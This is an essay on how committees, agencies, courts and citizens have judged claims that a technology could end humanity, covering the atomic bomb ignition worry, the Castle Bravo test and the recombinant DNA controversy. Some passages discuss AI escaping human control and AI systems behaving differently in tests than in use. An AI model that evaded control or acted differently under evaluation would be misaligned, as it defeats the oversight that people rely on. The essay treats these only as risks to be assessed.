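# Who judges whether a new technology could destroy humanity: institutions, politics and historical precedents

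## What a body that judges existential risk has to decide

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Since the 1940s, scientists and officials have had to judge several claims that a new technology carried such a risk, including that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, that a particle collider would make a black hole, and that artificial intelligence (AI) would escape human control. Committees, courts, government agencies and companies have all made these judgments, with very different powers and access to the facts.

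The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the lasting destruction of that life's potential for "desirable" development. The word "premature" is needed because humanity will die out some day, if only through the heat death of the universe, and so only an early end can count as a catastrophe, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. "Desirable" is more contentious, because people disagree about which futures are worth having. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), list precise definitions and room for plural values among the difficulties that researchers in this field face.

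A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, such as many millions of deaths, that need not end humanity. The U.S. Code has its own definitions, limiting "existential risk" to human extinction and using "global catastrophic risk" for events that would significantly harm civilization or set it back worldwide. How much the difference matters depends on how one compares three outcomes, which Bostrom takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see a larger gap between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the gap between the two wars was far larger, because killing the last 1 per cent would also prevent all later human history.

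### Assessment and decision

Asking whether a technology is "safe enough" combines two questions. Risk assessment means judging what could happen and how likely it is. The risk decision means choosing whether to allow, restrict or stop the work, which also requires weighing benefits and values. A physicist may be able to estimate the chance that an experiment goes wrong, but can't use physics to decide whether the result is worth that chance.

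The American statute requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and report to committees of Congress every ten years. It gives them no power to halt anything as part of that duty. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) records that the department published its first assessment in the autumn of 2024. Such assessments can also be inconclusive. RAND, a research institute that studied six global catastrophic threats, found the uncertainties about AI too large to say with confidence how much that risk was changing.

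In practice, values affect risk assessments when data run out, because assessors have to choose between optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* quotes the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz, who wants assessors to make those assumptions explicit early. Experts also differ in how much risk they will accept. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* found that reviewers disagreed substantially about the risks of the same projects and how to manage them. Research institutions therefore probably apply different standards, which can't all match what the public would accept.

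A worse failure is a politicised review, in which officials who want a particular answer shape the review to get it, by choosing its members, its question, its findings or what it may publish. *Educating about radiation risks in high schools* gives a much-quoted example of this pressure, the British crisis over mad cow disease in 1996. Government bodies declared that there was no risk before the scientific evidence was available, and kept saying so after contrary evidence had appeared. By contrast, a minister who reads an honest estimate and allows the work anyway has made a risk decision, possibly a bad one, and everyone can see who made it.

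### Why ordinary safety rules fit badly

Nobody can learn from an existential disaster the way regulators learn from plane crashes, because it allows no second try. Aircraft make roughly 100,000 commercial flights a day, a few crash each year, investigators find out why, and regulators change the rules. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, argued that features like the lack of a second try make "ordinary risk management ineffective". Humanity's long survival is some evidence that the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes is low, but it is little evidence about machines and organisms that people have only just learned to make.

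More diligence would not supply the missing data. The law review article *Uncertain Risks* (2022) argues that the whole purpose of experiments is to go beyond current knowledge, so uncertainty is unavoidable. Judgments then depend heavily on prior belief. Kammen, Shlyakhter and Wilson (1994), in *What Is the Risk of the Impossible?*, illustrate this with three reports from Fifth Avenue in New York. A witness who reports a dog running down the street needs almost no supporting evidence. One who reports a lion needs evidence such as an escape from the zoo, and one who reports a stegosaurus will convince nobody. Experts and the public share their expectations about dogs and dinosaurs, but they often disagree about what to expect from a new technology, and there may be no independent evidence to check a claim against.

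The body also has to decide whose expertise to rely on. The people who know enough to judge are usually the scientists who want to do the work, and they are experts in the science rather than in risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* warns that such scientists cannot necessarily be relied on to draw the right conclusions about risk from their own results. If they say the danger "appears fairly low" without first saying how low it would need to be to be acceptable, outsiders may reasonably suspect a public relations exercise.

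Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, propose putting a price on a study's estimated public risk and adding it to the study's cost. The estimate would come from either a central assessment or compulsory liability insurance. This might work well for an accident that kills thousands, but the insurance option fails for extinction because no insurer can pay out once humanity is gone, as Sundaram (2023) observes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*.

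### Two ways to be wrong

A body that judges existential risk can err by dismissing a real danger (a false negative) or by acting against one that doesn't exist (a false positive). Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, considered together with the consequences of that error.

The philosopher Heather Douglas explains the idea by comparing emergency rooms with criminal courts. Emergency room doctors want to avoid sending home a patient who is having a heart attack, so they give heart tracings and blood tests to many people with mild chest pain, most of whom turn out to be fine. They accept many false positives to keep false negatives rare. In a criminal court, a "positive" is a finding of guilt, and convicting an innocent person is so bad that the court puts the burden of proof on the prosecution and lets some guilty people go.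 Doctors and judges may be equally careful with evidence but require very different amounts of it before they act.

Douglas argues that society should not exempt scientists from thinking about the consequences of their mistakes, and that they should meet the same standard as everyone else. If she is right, a scientist needs more evidence to say "there is no danger" when the possible harm is the end of the world than when it is something minor, such as a rash.

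The simplest decision rule is to forgo the work if the probability of disaster times the loss exceeds the expected benefit. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. A sensible person stays out if the expected harm of going in outweighs the expected benefit, and does not first need proof that the lion is there.

In an invented example, an experiment would lead to a drug that saves 1,000 lives, but would kill all 8 billion people alive if it went wrong. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, so the experiment should not go ahead. At one in a hundred million, the expected loss is 80 lives, so it should go ahead. The break-even chance is one in 8 million. If the worst outcome were 100,000 deaths instead, the break-even chance would be one in a hundred.

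That calculation includes only people now living. Bostrom estimates that the Earth could support at least 10,000 trillion human lives over the time it stays habitable. If that figure is used as the loss, the break-even chance drops to one in ten trillion. Counting future people therefore lowers the threshold more than a millionfold without any new evidence about the experiment, and a panel of physicists has no special standing to decide whether to count them.

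### "Big bang, low bar"

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024), a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the worse a possible failure would be, "the more improbable it needs to be, before we can safely ignore it". He has tried to give this principle a slogan as memorable as "correlation is not causation". The title means that when the possible harm is very large, the bar for taking a warning seriously should be low.

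In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and suggested that such talk benefits technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a blog post from that month, complained that the editors had dismissed the concern without engaging with it. Price and Connelly (2023) responded in July with *Nature and the Machines*, which asked the journal to reconsider. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a draft from that October, notes that *Nature* had by then published a letter from the two of them arguing that AI governance must also deal with long-term risks.

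Price argues that anyone who dismisses the worry about AI bears the burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing it could lead to the loss of everything. Leading AI scientists of comparable standing disagree about whether to take the worry seriously. The editors could not have had the expertise to settle that dispute, let alone with the certainty the stakes require. Price therefore considers them reckless, even if AI turns out to be harmless.

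Others have made the editors' argument, and the better version of it is that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that these harms are real and that experts had been warning of them for years while the public heard about science fiction. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports a similar complaint from academic ethicists. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) adds that if industry leaders who signed a warning about extinction sincerely believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. Brauner and Chan (2023) answer in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people can discuss both kinds of harm, and Price says the same.

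Price seems right that a two-page editorial cannot show that a probability is small enough to ignore when the loss is this large, and that doubts about some speakers' motives don't show it either. But "worry about both" is a weaker reply than it looks, because regulators have limited time, as Price admits, and his principle gives them no way to divide it.

A critic with enough imagination can claim that almost any technology carries some tiny chance of ruin, and could therefore stop anything if tiny chances count. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price replies that listeners should rely on the expertise of whoever is raising the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. The first reply still requires someone to decide who the experts are. The second holds only if the claimed probabilities are supported by more than the standing of the people who state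 them. Price accepts that such estimates are rough and contested, but thinks there is no alternative to using them when a choice can't be avoided. That is fair, though it is also a reason to ask how each estimate was produced.

Caution can also harm people. Kammen and his co-authors warn that too much of it brings stagnation. Price (2024) grants the point in another essay, *Calling Attention to Elephants*, which is about neglected energy research. He writes that for hungry sailors, missing an island can be as deadly as hitting an iceberg. Some precautions are also frightening in themselves. Sundaram describes how Bostrom later proposed stronger surveillance and a global authority capable of "decisive action" for a world in which one discovery could destroy civilization. Bostrom concedes that this may not be desirable all things considered. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field has to account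 for the dangers of such exceptional measures.

Much of this argument weakens once a body can hear a warning without having to ban the technology. In the example of the hypothetical drug, suppose that a year's review would detect any real danger without fail, but would lose 100 of the 1,000 lives the drug would save. At a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, going straight ahead loses 7,000 lives on balance and a ban saves nobody, while the review saves about 900. At one in a hundred million, going straight ahead saves 920 on balance and the review still saves 900, so the review is slightly worse. Real reviews are less reliable than this one, and a report that puts the danger at one in a billion may have a much higher chance than that of being wrong. Still, the example shows how a danger can be worth reviewing long before anyone has made the case for a ban.

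Price mostly asks for the risk to get a hearing. In the elephants essay he says he is far more confident that the risk needs study than about what the study would find. But he blurs hearing and permission when he proposes the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. A limit like that is a standard for permission, and it needs a separate argument about benefits and about who bears the risk. The principle still supports two duties, neither of which requires anyone to stop the work. One is a duty to investigate, which grows with the stakes. The other is a duty on anyone who dismisses a warning to explain why the chance is small enough.

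### The candidates and the five questions

Somebody has to do the looking, and somebody, perhaps somebody else, has to decide.

- The developers know the most and can act fastest, but in self-assessment they judge work that they want to do.
- A scientific academy can gather experts from outside the project and, as Price hopes, stand back from the noise, though it usually has no power to stop anything.
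- A government agency can demand documents and withhold money or a licence, and it answers to politicians who may want a particular result.
- A court can order a halt after hearing both sides, but its judges may be unable to follow the science.
- An international panel can speak to many countries at once, and tends to be slow and to depend on what those countries let it see.
- The public would bear the loss and so has the best claim to say how much risk is tolerable, with the least time and information for working out how large the risk is.

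Any of these may act through a committee formed for one question or through a permanent institution, called a standing body. Any of them may also call for a moratorium, an agreed or imposed halt to the work, usually until someone has assessed the risk. Asking the same five questions about every case makes it easier to compare what they have done.

1. Who asked for the assessment? A worried insider, a hostile neighbour and a minister under pressure will frame the problem differently.
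2. Who sat on it, and what did they stand to gain or lose from the answer?
3. What could they see? Some panels had the raw data and some had only what the developers chose to show them.
4. Who could stop the work, and did that person or body have to listen?
5. How did the judgement hold up?

The fifth question, whether the panel judged correctly, is the hardest to answer. An experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone would leave everyone alive 999 times out of 1,000, so a panel that cleared it may just have been lucky. Price compares taking such a risk to reckless driving, which is an offence even when nobody gets hurt. A panel that stopped harmless work may never find out that it was wrong. Usually, people can only check whether later evidence supported the reasons the panel gave.

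## The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, 1942–1946

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer led a small group of physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, in working on the theory of an atomic bomb. He would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among those present. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Teller was already thinking about a bigger weapon that would use the heat of a fission explosion to start fusion, in which light nuclei join together and release energy, in a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. This raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might also start fusion in the air.

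In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), Bethe recalled that Teller came into the office and asked whether two nitrogen nuclei in the air might collide, react and release a lot of energy. Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Oppenheimer took the train from Berkeley, and Compton drove him to a lake in Michigan where Compton had a holiday home, according to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). The two men concluded that they needed experiments to rule out the danger.

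Meanwhile Bethe had calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller soon agreed, as did Oppenheimer when he returned. Nobody appointed a committee to examine the question, though Konopinski later did a fuller calculation. The worry became something of a laboratory joke. Just before the first test, codenamed Trinity, on 16 July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, briefly thought that it had caught fire.

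### Why a nuclear fire needs more than heat

Teller worried that the nuclei of nitrogen, the main gas in air, might fuse. "Ignite" is a slightly misleading word for this, because ordinary burning is a chemical reaction with oxygen. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other and fuse only if they collide very hard. Extreme heat makes them move fast enough to do so. When two fuse, they can produce a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which fly off with up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy between them. These hit and heat neighbouring nuclei, which may then fuse too.

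The hot nuclei also pass energy to the electrons around them. When a fast electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes the hot region. Fusion can therefore spread only if it releases energy faster than radiation carries it away. Otherwise, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out.

### Report LA-602

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, a Los Alamos technician, set out the full argument in a classified report, LA-602, dated 14 August 1946. They divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain and called the result the "safety factor". A safety factor above 1 meant the reaction could not sustain itself.

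Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every sufficiently hard collision led to fusion, that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV, and that all of this energy stayed near where it was released. They also checked whether hydrogen in the steam that a bomb might raise from the sea could increase the danger, and whether the products of one reaction could cause others.

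At lower temperatures, the calculated energy losses were thousands of times larger than the gains. The gap narrowed as the air got hotter, and at around 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees, the safety factor (the ratio of losses to gains) fell to about 1.6. The three physicists called this small margin disquieting.

They also argued that no bomb could get the air that hot. An alpha particle travels about 57 metres before losing its energy, so a sphere of air with that radius would have to reach the dangerous temperature all at once. They estimated that this would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that works through the report, estimates that the Trinity bomb fell short by a factor of about 100 million. In a sphere that large, electrons would also lose energy to the light passing through it, which would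 widen the margin further.

LA-602 still ends with doubts. It allows that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going, and that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do catastrophic harm worldwide through shock and radioactive contamination. It recommends further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

The report LA-602 was finished thirteen months after the Trinity test, so it can't be what cleared the test. Popular accounts often reverse the order. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), for example, dates Teller and Konopinski's report to some six months before the test. The physicists did have Bethe's 1942 estimate and some calculations by Konopinski, and Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943. Bethe insisted that the matter was "absolutely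 clear" before the test. But Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, though, and it suited him to make the earlier test look riskier.

### Compton's "three in a million"

The best-known figure for the risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton in *American Weekly*. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent, Compton said that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Kent's version is probably right, since "slightly less" makes more sense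 if Compton was comparing a result with a limit he had already set.

Nobody has produced the calculation behind Compton's figure. Kent points out that LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and no results from which anyone could derive one. When the physicist H.C. Dudley revived the interview in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied the next year that there was "no chance whatever" of a bomb igniting the atmosphere. He wrote that there were many excellent reasons to oppose nuclear war and no need to add an untrue one. In 2000 Kent asked him about the figure through an intermediary, and Bethe answered that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". He had already told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations.

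Bethe is a very good witness on the physics but less so on how people felt in 1945. In a comment that Horgan reproduces, the nuclear weapons historian Alex Wellerstein suggests that Bethe was sick of the subject by then and probably played down lingering concerns.

Buck printed the figure of three in a million, Compton apparently never corrected it, and no known calculation supports it. Kent infers that Compton did state the figure and believed it. If so, it is better evidence of the risk Compton was willing to accept than of the actual risk. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", but Germany had surrendered two months before the Trinity test.

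### Builders as judges

Someone inside the project raised the alarm three years before there was a bomb to test. The people who then assessed the risk were building the bomb. Bethe ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos and had helped to design Trinity's initiator, and Teller wanted weapons far more powerful than Trinity. They had access to all the relevant physics known at the time, but nobody had measured nitrogen fusion. By his own account, Compton could have stopped the work, but if Bethe is right, he decided without reading the analysis.

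The project was secret, so no outsider could object before the test. Public discussion began after the war, when Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time magazine reported.

An outsider objected in March 1946, when the Navy was preparing to explode a bomb under water. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote to Bethe that he knew little about nuclear physics, but that the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. He mostly feared a public backlash against science if the safety case later turned out to be flimsy. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, but it is unclear whether it changed anything.

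A federal laboratory today might not face much more outside control. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, argues that American law still leaves agencies to decide whether their own experiments are safe enough.

But secrecy may have made the assessors more candid. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were writing for colleagues with security clearance and had no public to reassure, so they could state their doubts in the last paragraph of their report. The physicists who later wrote safety reports on particle colliders were in a more awkward position because those reports were public.

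The judgement has held up well against calculations and measurements made after Trinity. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the analysis from first principles, and according to Wellerstein they reached essentially the same conclusion. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the fusion of nitrogen and other nuclei. One of the experimenters later said that, for security reasons, nobody told them directly what the data were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measurements showed nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed.

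### Castle Bravo

Some of the same community got a related calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Castle Bravo, its first test of a deliverable hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 5 or 6 megatons and got 15. The six-megaton forecast appears in a modern caption to the *Bulletin*'s online reprint of Bethe's *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* records that the blast overwhelmed the measuring instruments, and that a congressman on the atomic energy committee said "you might say it was out of control". The usual explanation is that the designers had treated lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the bomb's fuel, as inert, but in the explosion it broke up and produced tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fed the fusion.

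The Bravo test went wrong because of a process that nobody had included in the calculation, much the kind of error that LA-602 had not ruled out. The prediction was off by a factor of two and a half or three, more than LA-602's narrowest margin of 1.6.

That comparison is a bit unfair to LA-602. Bravo's designers tried to predict the most likely yield, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately overstated the energy gains and had a second barrier in the impossibly high temperature that ignition would require. Overstating the gains can compensate for many ordinary errors, but it can't guarantee that the list of reactions is complete. For nitrogen the list was probably complete enough, but after Bravo an outsider had good reason to ask weapons physicists for their worst case as well as their best estimate.

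### The "Compton constant"

People arguing about AI now cite the episode as a model of either diligence or recklessness. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sees it as a model of diligence. In 2025 he and three students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told the paper. He hopes that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

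Alex Zhao, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, takes the second view. In a comment on a 2026 petition about the pace of AI development, he wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the atmosphere's oxygen (the worry was actually about nitrogen) and tested the bomb anyway. He feared that an arms race with China would lead to similar gambles. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* replies that the scientists had ruled out the danger with reasonable certainty before the test. That seems right about the physics, but the essay relies heavily on LA-602, which was written after the test.

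Tegmark's proposal is oddly named after Compton, whose figure is the only one in this history that nobody can derive. The physicists calculated a ratio of energy losses to gains. They could do so because the danger depended only on whether gains exceeded losses, and they understood the physical laws governing both. Where they lacked a measurement, they could use a pessimistic value based on the size of a nucleus, and others could later measure the real one. Those measurements would apply to the atmosphere because nitrogen behaves the same way there as in an accelerator.

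Nobody has an equivalent condition for losing control of an AI system. Control might be lost in several ways, some of which depend on what companies and governments do with the system, and the system may behave differently in tests than in use. No known scientific law supplies a worst-case value for the missing quantities. A team could still build a model and calculate a 90 per cent chance of losing control, but another team could choose different assumptions and calculate 1 per cent, without either making an arithmetic error.

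Making companies try the calculation still has some value. If a company publishes a number and shows how it got there, outsiders can attack its assumptions, which they can't do if the company only says it is confident. It might be more useful to ask for an analysis closer to LA-602, one that uses pessimistic assumptions wherever evidence is missing, estimates how far the system is from the point of danger, and lists what it leaves out. Developers attempt part of this with their own safety thresholds. But under Tegmark's proposal, at least as he put it to The Guardian, the companies would do the calculation themselves, so the builders would again be judging their own work unless someone else could check it before release.

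## Recombinant DNA: scientists, a federal committee and a city council

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to do this with enzymes that cut DNA at particular places. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it will join. A researcher could splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the gene each time it divided.

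Scientists began to worry about recombinant DNA in 1971, before the method was ready. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the experiment. Biologists also feared that harmless bacteria might acquire genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. Pollack called the situation "pre-Hiroshima", but the fears were of epidemics and cancer, which fit the definition of a global catastrophic risk better than that of an existential one.

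### The Berg letter

In June 1973, biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that EcoRI could splice DNA from different sources. Those still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who chose six colleagues and met with them for one day in April 1974.

Their letter, published that July, asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. The letter also urged caution with other animal DNA and called for an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting.

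Nobody could enforce this moratorium, but biologists seem to have largely kept to it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, pledged to stop experiments he had already begun and argued for tighter limits. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson thought the Academy had been too pompous.

### Asilomar

The international meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The scientists were people doing or planning the research, experts on its hazards, and others the session chairmen chose. Berg decided the final list. The journalists agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended.

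Four of the five subjects on the programme were scientific, and the fifth was ethics and law. Neither biological weapons nor the genetic alteration of people had a session of its own. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter, signed by molecular biologists among others, arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Some scientific expertise was missing too. When Anderson asked the panel on plasmids which of them had handled germs that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little experience.

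The participants agreed that the barriers around an experiment should match its estimated risk. These could be physical, such as air locks, or biological, meaning bacteria, plasmids or viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

| Level | Typical work | Main precautions |
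|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that don't normally swap genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Cloning animal virus DNA or random pieces of mammal DNA | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
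| High | Work that could make an organism severely harmful | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weak organisms |

Scientists were to postpone some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture whose products might be harmful.

The four levels were less exact than they look. Working groups for each field drafted proposals, but the virus group misunderstood the schedule and wrote its draft the night before the conference opened. Berg and the other organisers wrote the overall statement on the last night. They admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". On the final morning, shortly before lunch, Berg called for a show of hands. Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, protested that he couldn't support wording he had not seen.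 Four or five people voted against. The participants never got to one section, apparently about monitoring compliance, and the organisers dropped it from the published statement.

### Restraint or self-defence?

People usually describe Asilomar as an act of responsible self-restraint, and much of the history supports that. The biologists warned about the dangers of their own work, stopped some of it before anyone was known to have been hurt, and published an account of how little they knew.

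A less flattering reading is that the scientists regulated themselves to keep legislators from doing it. Fredrickson's history has evidence for this too. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, worried aloud about proposals "crystallizing into legislation". On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, described the lawsuits they might face, and mentioned that the secretary of labor could get authority over the rules. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then resolved to unite and show that they could finish the job themselves.

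Self-restraint probably explains the 1974 letter better than fear of legislation does, since there is little sign that legislators were taking an interest by then. Fear of legislation helps to explain why a divided meeting accepted a hurried statement the morning after the lawyers spoke. But it is odd to accuse the scientists of keeping government out when they had asked a federal agency to write the rules, although that agency funded much of their research.

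NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after Asilomar and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976, with physical containment levels numbered P1 to P4. Aidinoff and Kaiser note in *We've Been Here Before* that the guidelines drew heavily on Asilomar and covered researchers with NIH funding. The guidelines did not cover industrial laboratories. NIH could therefore set conditions on work it funded, but it was both promoting and policing the research.

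### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

Harvard University wanted to convert a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for P3 work. Some of its biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, called a public hearing for the day NIH released its guidelines. Time's *Doomsday* quotes his warning that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". After a second hearing in July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to create a review board. The moratorium was later extended and lasted until February 1977.

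The city manager, James Sullivan, picked the board by approaching residents from different walks of life and different parts of the city. In a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time fighting over the neutrals. He had also rejected a board of scientists because he would struggle to find any who had not already taken a side, and because residents had complained about scientists controlling experiments in which they had an interest.

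They included a businessman and former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun from a Catholic hospital, a former councillor and a public health nurse. None had experience of biology research, according to Cambridge Day (2026). It counts seven members, while The Harvard Crimson counted eight. "Lay" is not quite accurate, though, because Sullivan also appointed a doctor certified in infectious diseases. The board may therefore have been better equipped than Asilomar's plasmid panel to judge how infections behave in people.

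Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research could harm public health within the city. The board could request documents from the universities' safety committees and, with his approval, hire consultants. It met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury. Harvard and MIT researchers explained their plans at open meetings, and on other evenings the board hosted debates over rival safety rules.

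In December 1976 the board recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made these law:

- All P3 experiments had to use specially weakened organisms, at a standard called EK2.
- Laboratories had to train staff, test their bacteria for antibiotic resistance, try to monitor workers' gut bacteria, and report unusual illnesses.
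- Each institution's safety committee needed a community member with no ties to the institution.
- A new city committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories.
- Nobody could do work in the city that NIH considered too dangerous for P3 with EK2.
- If NIH later moved an experiment to a lower level of containment, the city committee had to approve the change.

Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. Vellucci tried and failed to get a complete ban instead, then joined a unanimous vote for the ordinance on 7 February 1977, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

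### Should the public judge?

The case for involving more people in judging risk extends beyond laboratories. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that a small group with unusual values has defined existential risk and shaped the proposed remedies. They call its outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope of moving beyond human biology, the aim of maximising total well-being, and the belief that effects on the far future matter most. Under its original definition of existential risk, humanity would suffer a catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much further technology, because it would have missed its potential. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put that future in the same category as extinction. They want researchers to study catastrophes separately from judging which societies are good, and to use surveys and public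 deliberation to learn what people outside the field want.

Asilomar fits part of this complaint. Molecular biologists defined the danger mainly as accidental escape and proposed containment, which let most of their work continue. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* pointed out that such scientists' personal gains and risks can differ from those of most working people.

Cambridge is a weaker test of Cremer and Kemp's proposal than its admirers suggest. The residents answered a public health question that Sullivan had written for them. They didn't redefine the risk or decide whether genetic engineering was desirable. They were also hand-picked, and included a former mayor and a partner in an engineering firm. Cremer and Kemp, following the political theorist Hélène Landemore, define an elite as a group with decision-making power whose members a random draw would be unlikely to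 select. The panel comes fairly close to that definition, though it could only advise.

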